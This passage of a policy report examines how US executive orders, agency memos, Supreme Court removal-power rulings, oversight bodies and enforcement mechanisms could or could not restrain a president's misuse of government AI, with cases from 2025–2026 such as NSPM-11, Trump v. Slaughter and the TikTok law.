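Congress now lacks the Republican votes needed to override a president. At least half of the Republican senators in 1973 voted to override Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution. In the 2026 votes on Iran, no more than four Republican senators supported ending the war, though it was far more unpopular than most wars presidents have to defend, and several of those four changed sides under pressure. Even with their new seats, House Democrats will be 30 votes short of an override, whereas in 1975 they had enough votes on their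 own. Nixon's resignation also replaced a hostile president with Ford, who signed many of the reforms, whereas Trump is due to stay in office until January 2029.

The evidence is also weaker than it was after Watergate. Watergate and the Church Committee gave Congress named victims and the officials who had targeted them, and nothing comparable about government AI was public by early December 2026. The Anthropic dispute was over what the Pentagon might do with AI. The strike on a school in Iran did happen, but Congress has long left such matters to the military. An accident at an AI company would lead legislators to regulate companies rather than the government.

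Democrats could look for such evidence from January, when they gain the power to issue subpoenas. An investigation that began then might finish during the 2028 campaign, and a candidate who promised reform, as Carter did, could sign the resulting bills in 2029 if elected. This schedule would leave existing tools unregulated for two more years. The investigation would also depend on agencies having kept records. The Church Committee could read the FBI's memos, but investigators could not obtain an analyst's prompts to an AI system if the agency had deleted them. The targeting records in the Senate's defense draft would not help, because they leave out what the FBI or the tax authority asks AI to find out about Americans.

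## Executive orders, agency memos and directives, and how easily they are undone

Presidents and their appointees wrote most of the US rules on how federal agencies may use AI, and a new president can replace those rules without Congress's approval. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the Trump administration replaced nearly all the rules it inherited from President Biden. It kept much of their content but dropped several parts that would have hindered a leader who wanted to use AI against opponents.

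### How an order is issued and whom it binds

White House staff or an agency usually drafts an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is the White House budget office, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel review it, the president signs it, and the government publishes it. A presidential memorandum can have the same legal force, but the president can keep national security memoranda secret. Below the president, the OMB director signs memos to agency heads, and the secretary or deputy secretary of defense signs Pentagon directives.

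Executive orders, agency memos and directives all bind federal employees, because those employees work under the president, but they bind companies and citizens only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

An order can therefore limit a general or an agency head, who risks dismissal for breaking it, but it does not limit the president. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the gist of a secret opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which held that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not issue a new one. Under that reading, a published order may already have exceptions the public cannot see.

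A president can formally revoke an executive order with one signature. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, as one of 78 orders and memoranda on a single list.

Agencies sometimes need to do more to undo a memo. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from ending a programme, created by a memo, that shielded from deportation people brought to the country as children, because the homeland security department had not properly considered how much those people relied on it. But hundreds of thousands of people knew they would lose something and could sue, whereas someone protected by a limit on surveillance seldom knows about the searches it prevented.

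Regulations are somewhat harder to evade. In 1973, Robert Bork carried out Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, although a Justice Department regulation allowed dismissal only for "extraordinary improprieties". A federal judge later held the dismissal illegal, but by then Bork had abolished the regulation, and the prosecutor did not get his job back.

### Why outsiders can rarely enforce one

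Trump's latest instructions on military and intelligence AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), end with the usual clause denying that they create any right "enforceable at law or in equity". Even without this clause, suing to enforce the instructions would be difficult, because the main statute for challenging agency decisions does not cover the president and courts usually treat internal guidance as a matter of management. People do win cases against orders that break a law, but they very rarely persuade a court to make the executive obey its own memo.

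Guidance can also lose its effect without being revoked. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a hostile executive could largely escape these principles without revoking them.

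### The rules for civilian agencies

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set more than a hundred tasks for federal agencies. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report to the government when they trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

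The order also required OMB to write rules for agencies' own use of AI, which OMB issued in March 2024 as memo M-24-10. Revoking the order did not cancel the memo, because OMB had issued it separately and under a statute. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise it, and OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with special rules | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
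| Before use | Test the system and assess its impact | Kept |
| During use | Monitor it, train staff, keep human oversight | Kept |
| Discrimination | Assess and reduce it, and consult affected groups | Separate duties dropped; agencies still seek feedback from users and the public |
| People harmed by a decision | Notice, human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal kept; notice and opt-out dropped |
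| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Officials and records | Chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses | Kept |

Both memos require agencies to stop using tools that do not comply, but they let an agency's own chief AI officer waive the rules and do not cover national security systems. The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, because someone who never learns that software contributed to a decision is unlikely to appeal it.

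OMB also replaced its 2024 memo on buying AI. The new version, M-25-22, still protects agencies from dependence on a single supplier and puts more emphasis on buying American systems.

### National security

Biden signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, in October 2024. A framework published with it forbade agencies to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech and assembly, or to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework.

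NSPM-11 forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights lip service. That may be too harsh, since NSPM-11 also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties, and Trump asked officials to model new rules for national security systems on M-25-21 where appropriate. But the change of wording matters because the 2024 framework described a forbidden act, while NSPM-11 mostly forbids what the law or a superior has not allowed. Officials who want to monitor a protest movement could therefore authorise the monitoring first.

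NSPM-11 also requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering, without the government's approval, AI systems the agencies depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. An executive memorandum can therefore remove a check in the private sector as well as inside the government.

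### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks cancelled and reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent, and can also cancel the whole directive.

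The directive leaves out much that would matter in a seizure of power. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyber operations, so it would not restrict surveillance drones or a president's use of AI to break into the military's own systems. Forethought notes that no specific rule covers general-purpose AI in the military, which could eventually command whole battalions. At present a drone can count as an autonomous weapon, but the software that combines sensor data and picks its target does not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat that software as a weapon in its own right.

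The update that Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September 2026, and NSPM-11 requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but they also give the department regular chances to loosen the rule. That is one reason several senators want a statute to require human judgment.

### Rules the public cannot read

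Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so the published text may not be the whole policy. Biden's memorandum had one too. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an adversary could exploit a list of what American weapons will not do. But the public cannot tell whether an annex adds or removes safeguards.

The military can also withhold rules that are not classified. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who saw the text found that it anticipated "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The only edition available to the public was from 2018. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions. That may be true today, but the public cannot check it against the revised doctrine. A statute on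 military AI could require the department to publish its rules, or at least send them to the congressional committees within a fixed number of days.

### Neutral AI, early access and the White House accord

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 OMB told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. If a supplier fails to correct a breach, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing its system. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

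Forethought wants Congress to refine these requirements and put them into statute. A leader would find it harder to use an honest model to produce propaganda or fabricate a case against an opponent. But the executive judges what is neutral, and the order gives diversity programmes as its example of ideological dogma. A hostile executive could use the same test against a model that accurately described an election the president falsely claimed to have won. If Congress adopts the principle, a court or an independent body should decide disputes about it.

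The early-access order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft set 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a still earlier version would have made the scheme mandatory. AI companies helped draft the order, and many wanted a shorter period, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. The final text disclaims any power to require licences. Companies with government contracts may still find it hard to refuse early access, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*.

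The order is meant to let agencies repair weaknesses in their software before anyone else can use a new model to attack them. However, it also gives the executive a month's head start with the strongest hacking tools, and gives Congress and the courts nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of exclusive access on a larger scale. Congress could keep the defensive benefit and reduce the danger by requiring a log of what agencies do with the models during those weeks.

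On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to supervise all of it. The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. The accord has no legal force, and Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor or standard testing method.

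The accord has some value against a company leader who tries to build a secret loyalty into a model, because an outside audit might catch it. It does almost nothing about misuse by the government, because its controls are meant to ensure that models behave as their makers intend. A model that compiled a list of the president's critics on an official's instructions would satisfy those controls.

### Why some rules outlast the president who wrote them

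OMB could not rescind its 2024 memo without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and to update that guidance every two years for a decade. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for sensitive information, and directs OMB to address privacy and civil liberties in AI contracts.

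These laws require guidance but leave most of its content to the president's appointees. Although the 2020 act calls for best practices on reducing bias, OMB dropped the separate duties on discrimination in 2025. OMB also issued its first memo about two and a half years late. A statute meant to restrain a hostile executive would have to contain the limit itself, such as a ban on tracking lawful protesters, and leave only technical details to OMB.

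Contracts, budgets and staff habits also preserve some rules. A contract term lasts until the contract ends or the parties change it, but the government can push hard for changes, as Hegseth did in January 2026 when he demanded that suppliers accept any lawful use. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which opened under Biden, continued testing models after the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Agencies had already appointed chief AI officers and begun assessing their systems, so the new administration could keep those requirements with little effort.

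Survival of this kind is weak evidence of how rules would fare under a hostile executive. Testing and inventories help any president whose agencies are buying software, while a ban on tracking people for their political activity mainly protects the people who would be tracked. The Trump administration kept the first kind of rule and replaced the second with vaguer language. A president with worse intentions would probably do the same.

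### The case for using orders anyway

Executive orders can produce rules faster than legislation. OMB issued its first rules on agencies' use of AI five months after Biden signed his order, while the Senate's draft on military AI still had not become law six months after the committee wrote it. Orders are also easy to correct, which matters when nobody yet knows which safeguards work. For example, requiring a human to approve every decision may turn out to be useless if officials approve everything, but OMB can rewrite a memo containing that requirement in weeks.

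Presidents can also test ideas that Congress later adopts. In December 2020, Trump ordered agencies to inventory their AI uses. Congress required the inventories by law two years later, Biden's OMB expanded them, and Trump's OMB kept them in 2025. Senators could likewise borrow the Pentagon's phrase about human judgment because the department had worked under it for more than a decade.

The danger of an executive order is that it may satisfy the demand for a law. After the Church Committee investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders, it proposed a statute against assassination. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in February 1976, partly to head off legislation, and Congress never passed the statute. A later order keeps the ban in force, but presidents have interpreted it as not covering killings they describe as self-defence, such as the drone strike on the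 Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. Supporters of the White House accord could similarly argue that a statute on AI companies is unnecessary because a voluntary commitment already covers the same issues.

An order is therefore most useful when its supporters treat it as a draft law and try to get Congress to pass it while the president still agrees with it. Even then, Congress may set a time limit. The duty to keep AI inventories lasts only five years, so it will expire around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it, and any renewal will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

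## Oversight bodies after the Supreme Court's rulings on the President's power to fire

A law that makes agencies log their AI searches does little unless someone reads the logs and can act on them. Congress has often given such work to independent agencies. These are agencies whose leaders are protected by statute from being fired for political reasons (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

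### The dispute over who controls the executive branch

Unitary executive theory holds that the US Constitution gives the president control of everyone who exercises executive power. Its supporters rely on Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". They argue that the president needs subordinates to execute the laws, and that a subordinate he cannot dismiss could use executive power against his wishes, leaving voters unable to tell whom to blame.

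Opponents reply that the Constitution mentions no power to dismiss officials, apart from impeachment, and leaves it to Congress to create the offices and set their terms. They argue that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed includes obeying the laws that limit dismissals.

In 1789, the First Congress debated whether the president could fire department heads, and it created the first departments on the understanding that he could. The Supreme Court took the same view of the president's power in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress could not impose that condition.

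Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". After Humphrey died, his executor sued for Humphrey's unpaid salary and won unanimously. The Court reasoned that the commission exercised no executive power because it acted partly as an arm of Congress and partly as an arm of the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

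In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court struck down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau director's protection from being fired at will, because one person headed the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by giving the bureau several heads, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that ruled out that solution.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he fired her and the other Democratic commissioner. He alleged no misconduct, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

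In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the text of Article II, the debates of 1789 and *Myers*. He wrote that later cases had left almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor* and that the Court was overruling whatever remained.

The opinion matters to an AI regulator mainly because of which powers it counts as executive. Roberts named three that the FTC holds: making rules with the force of law, investigating businesses and ruling on their cases in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. An AI commission that set safety standards, fined companies or took agencies to court would need at least one of these powers. The president could therefore dismiss its members at will, even if Congress gave them long terms and divided the seats evenly between the parties.

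Roberts argued that insulating officials from the president does not free them from politics, because it tends to make them more dependent on Congress. He also said Slaughter's position had no clear limit, since it would let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department from the president's control. He wrote that when power is exercised badly, the people know whom to blame and "whom to fire".

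That last argument is much weaker for a body that watches the president. Voters cannot punish surveillance they don't know about, and they cannot vote out a president in a second term. The point about limits is stronger. Congress could fill an insulated AI regulator with one party's allies shortly before losing power, and the next government would be stuck with them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution's silence leaves limits on firing to Congress and the president, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies. She pointed out that the other safeguards Congress wrote into these bodies depend on protection from dismissal. For example, a president can get around a rule that both parties must hold seats by firing everyone from the other party. By the day of the ruling, the five-member FTC had two commissioners left.

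Sotomayor also asked what the ruling means for officials below the top. Older precedents let Congress protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from being fired. The majority did not overrule those precedents, but its reasoning could apply to these employees too. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad". Job protections matter because an AI-enabled seizure of power would still need some staff to run the systems, and those employees are more likely to refuse an order if they cannot be fired for it. Early in 2026, the administration had already moved to exempt tens of thousands more positions from the usual civil service protections.

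### What happens to the powers of an agency that loses its independence

When the Court strikes down a removal protection, it normally leaves the rest of the statute in place, so the agency keeps its powers and the president gains control of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned in a separate opinion that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency and then face a new rule or prosecution from another. He added that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it granted by a simple majority.

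An AI regulator could make a seizure of power easier if the president can fire its commissioners. Suppose Congress created a commission in 2029 with power to license advanced models, and a later president wanted an AI company to drop its contractual limits on surveillance. He could fire the commissioners and have their replacements withhold the company's licence.

Drafters can reduce the danger by giving a regulator narrow powers and adding a fallback clause that ends those powers if a court strikes down the members' protection from dismissal. Courts generally respect such explicit instructions. But a president who wanted no regulation could then get rid of the powers by challenging the protection in court.

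### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the bank's board. The law allows governors to be removed only "for cause", and no president had tried to dismiss one before in the bank's 111-year history.

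Roberts wrote this opinion too. He and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. Roberts rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review a president's reasons, and said that a cause must be substantial and show unfitness for the post. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump had instead written on social media that she "must resign, now!!!" The Court did not say whether the allegations are true, and Trump may try again to fire her if he follows the procedure.

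The government had not disputed that the protection was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas had. Roberts responded that the founders deliberately kept monetary policy away from politicians and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, had directors who answered to private shareholders, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors.

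An AI regulator could make a similar argument from principle. Politicians are tempted to misuse control of AI for short-term advantage, much as they are tempted to print money before an election, and public confidence depends on resisting both. But the Court based the exception on history, and no founding-era institution resembles an AI regulator. Congress could not avoid this problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because a footnote in *Cook* declines to endorse new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Fed could probably still supervise how banks use AI, as part of its existing work.

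*Slaughter* leaves a little more room for independent offices. Roberts listed other offices whose status the ruling does not settle, including the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. He also said that Congress may set up independent bodies "to assist it with its functions", drawing on a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission that contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. All six justices in the majority except Thomas joined the part of the opinion on these unsettled offices.

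Under *Cook*, if Congress gives an official of such a body a fixed term and allows removal only for cause, courts will now presume that the official is entitled to notice and a hearing, and they may keep the official in office during a lawsuit. This helps drafters only where the removal protection is constitutional.

### Watchdogs the president has already dismissed

Two existing kinds of watchdog can examine how the government uses technology, and Trump dismissed members of both within days of returning to office.

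The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. Its five members, no more than three of them from one party, have a right to see classified records but can only advise and report. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the board concluded that the National Security Agency had no sound legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme the following year. The board has often been unable to work because presidents and the Senate left its seats empty. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no confirmed members until 2012.

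In late January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left one Republican and too few members to open new reviews. Two of the three sued. The statute does not expressly protect members from dismissal, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton inferred that protection from the board's purpose, reasoning that members cannot independently oversee the president's agencies if he can fire them at will. An appeals court suspended Walton's order on 1 July, which kept the members out of office during the appeal.

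*Slaughter* weakens their case but does not quite defeat it. The board issues no orders, so it resembles the investigative bodies that Roberts set apart. But Congress placed it in the executive branch and told it to advise the president as well as Congress. A new board to oversee the government's use of AI would have a better claim to independence if Congress placed it in the legislative branch and explicitly protected its members from being fired.

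Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies. They are entitled to the agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, but they cannot order the agency to change anything. The heads of several departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but must report this to Congress. Inspectors general have nevertheless exposed serious abuses. In 2007, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the FBI had misused its power to demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval.

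The president may remove an inspector general for any reason, but he must tell Congress 30 days beforehand. After Trump removed several in his first term, Congress strengthened the rule in 2022 by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons. On 24 January 2025 he dismissed about 17 of them without notifying Congress. Eight sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had plainly broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could send Congress a notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

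The statute therefore failed even though the judge accepted that the president had violated it. A notice rule gives members of Congress an opportunity to object before the president acts, but once the president has ignored the rule, a court can do little to restore that opportunity.

### Designs for an AI oversight body

In every federal design, the more an oversight body can compel, the more executive power it exercises and the easier it is for the president to control. The table shows who controls each kind of body and what it can do.

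| Body | Who appoints | Who can fire | What it may see | What it may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commission | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | Records it demands from companies | Binding rules and penalties |
| Inspector general | Usually the president, with Senate consent | President, after 30 days' notice | Its own agency's records | Nothing binding on the agency |
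| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | President, with Senate consent, for 15 years | Congress, by impeachment or joint resolution | Most agency records, but fewer on intelligence | Nothing, though it can sue over withheld funds |
| Special court | Chief justice, from sitting judges | Nobody, short of impeachment | What the government files | That a search stop or never begin |
| Advisory commission in Congress | Leaders of both parties | Whoever the statute names | What agencies hand over | Nothing |
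| State agency | Governor, legislature or voters | Depends on state law | Records of the state and of some companies | Changes by state bodies and companies |

The GAO is the strongest existing model of a body whose head the president cannot fire. Congress once tried to give that head, the comptroller general, the power to decide spending cuts that the president had to make. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck this down 7–2, holding that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. So the GAO could report that an agency had used AI to monitor lawful protesters, but Congress could not give it the power to shut the system down.

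*Slaughter* may also weaken the GAO's one enforcement power, its right to sue over withheld funds. Roberts described the discretionary power to go to court as core to executive authority, so a president's lawyers could argue that an officer of Congress may not hold it. The Supreme Court has not settled that question. An AI statute would do better to rely on the GAO for information and let another party bring the lawsuits.

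The GAO can also struggle to get information. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal. A statute could avoid some of these disputes by requiring agencies to send the GAO a copy of each AI search log automatically, which would also keep an agency from destroying the only copy. Presidents would probably claim that some logs are privileged, so Congress could make funding for an AI system conditional on delivery of its logs.

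A court can refuse permission, and the president cannot fire its judges. The chief justice picks the FISA court's eleven judges from sitting federal judges, who keep their ordinary judgeships for life. Congress could similarly require a judge's approval before an agency used AI to search Americans' messages for political associations. But judges decide only the cases brought to them and cannot inspect an agency on their own initiative. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. A court of this kind therefore needs an independent investigator to check what the government tells it. A president may also bypass the court, as President Bush did after 2001.

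An advisory commission is easier to enact because it threatens nobody directly. Congress created one on AI and national security in 2018, and members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. If a commission only investigates and reports, Congress may appoint whomever it likes, and the president need not have any say in firing the members. Such a commission can publish evidence and could receive complaints from officials who don't trust their own agency. It would have trouble with an administration that refused to cooperate. A House committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

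States have more freedom to design these bodies, because Article II binds only the federal government. Roberts noted that in the 1780s almost every state's governor needed a council's consent to act, a model the framers rejected for the presidency. A state legislature could give an AI auditor a fixed term and real power over police departments, if the state's own constitution allowed it. The auditor could not inspect the FBI or give it orders. But companies often sell similar models to state and federal agencies, so a state that tested a model before buying it might find a hidden loyalty in it that federal buyers had missed or chosen to ignore.

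Congress could also improve the 30-day notice rule for inspectors general. After *Slaughter*, a president would probably argue that even this delay is unconstitutional, since Roberts grouped dismissal with pardons and vetoes as a power that Congress cannot limit. Congress could replace the delay with a requirement that, on the day of any dismissal, the office send its open AI investigations to the congressional committees and preserve its records. The president could still fire the official but would find it harder to suppress the investigations.

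Congress could go further by using its control of funding, which Gorsuch named as one of its remaining tools. A statute could cut off funding for a sensitive AI system whenever its watchdog's post has gone 60 days without a Senate-confirmed holder. The rule should apply to every vacancy, including those caused by death or resignation, to answer the objection that it punishes dismissals. The president could still nominate a loyalist, but a Senate controlled by the other party could refuse to confirm one. The system would then lose its funding until he nominated someone the Senate would accept.

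## Enforcement that does not depend on the President's prosecutors

An inspector general who finds a crime in an agency's AI logs can only refer it to the Justice Department, which brings nearly all federal criminal charges. The president directs that department and can pardon people for federal crimes even before they are charged, as Ford did for Nixon. On the first day of his second term, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A president who wanted officials to ignore a limit on government AI could promise them pardons.

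A presidential pardon covers only federal offences. It doesn't stop a state from prosecuting or cancel a private person's claim for damages, so limits that states or private citizens can enforce are harder for a president to get around. If only federal prosecutors can enforce a limit, the president doesn't need pardons, because he can tell them not to act.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to give up control of the app's US business. The House voted 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government would use the app to collect data or spread propaganda. Any app store or hosting company that kept serving TikTok after 19 January 2025 risked a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per American user, or roughly $850 billion for about 170 million users. The *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division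 D* (AGORA, 2024), the House bill that supplied these provisions, stated that the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He granted four more extensions, of 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, according to the lawsuit described in Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026).

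Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January 2025 and restored it in February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them that they were safe. In letters of 5 April, published as the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told each company that it had broken no law and "irrevocably" gave up any claims against them. Congress had made the Attorney General the law's only enforcer, and Bondi promised to intervene in lawsuits by others trying to enforce it, to "guard the Attorney General's exclusive authority".

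Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. Presidents have often declined to enforce particular laws, and millions of TikTok users presumably welcomed the delay. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the act already contained a narrow way to delay, leaving no ambiguity that would let the president read in a broader one. He thinks the letters would probably not bind a later administration. The federal government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a president who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to pursue the earliest violations.

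In January 2026 a group of mostly American investors, some with close ties to Trump, took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent cap, and still owns the recommendation algorithm, which it licenses to the new company. The law forbids cooperation on the algorithm, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). In July the Justice Department's lawyers also concluded that an older law banning TikTok from government devices no longer covered the app's US version, according to Solmaz (2026), in *Justice Department says current US version of TikTok exempt*.

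Two people who own shares in the parent companies of Google and Facebook sued in March, saying the sale had cost them money. A former ByteDance employee who says he lost his job because of the sale joined them later. The government replied that they had missed a 90-day deadline and that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses. In July the appeals court left those questions to the judges who will decide the whole case, and by mid-November the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* showed no ruling. A fall in a competitor's share price is an odd basis for enforcing a national security law, but the statute provided no better one. A ban on selling unlawful surveillance tools to the government would be even easier to ignore if only the attorney general could enforce it, because its victims would rarely know it had been broken.

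### Prosecuting a president or his aides

A later president could order prosecutions that an earlier one had prevented. *Trump v. United States* (2024) greatly reduced the risk of later prosecution for presidents themselves. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for private ones. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that a charge would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch. Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, and prosecutors generally cannot use official acts as evidence of a private crime.

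The Court held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for allegedly pressing Justice Department officials to open sham investigations into the 2020 election. A president who ordered prosecutors to use AI against his rivals would therefore have a strong claim to immunity, whatever his purpose. Chief Justice Roberts argued that a president who fears prosecution will hesitate to act boldly. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a rival. Roberts called such warnings exaggerated but did not explain why the example was wrong. The ruling does not protect aides, who can still be prosecuted unless the president pardons them.

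Federal law once provided for investigations of senior officials that the president did not control. Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, an attorney general who received credible evidence against such an official had 90 days to look into it. Unless he found nothing worth pursuing, he had to ask three judges to appoint an independent counsel, whom he could dismiss only for good cause.

The Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Alexia Morrison, an independent counsel, was investigating whether Justice Department official Theodore Olson had misled Congress. The Court reasoned that she was a lower-ranking officer with a limited task, and that restricting her dismissal did not stop the president from doing his job. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, applying unitary executive theory to prosecutors.

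The law lapsed in 1999 because both parties had come to dislike it. Republicans resented Lawrence Walsh's long inquiry into the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran, and Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, which expanded from a land deal to an affair. Independent counsels also could not stop pardons. President George H. W. Bush pardoned former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger shortly before Weinberger was due to stand trial in Walsh's case.

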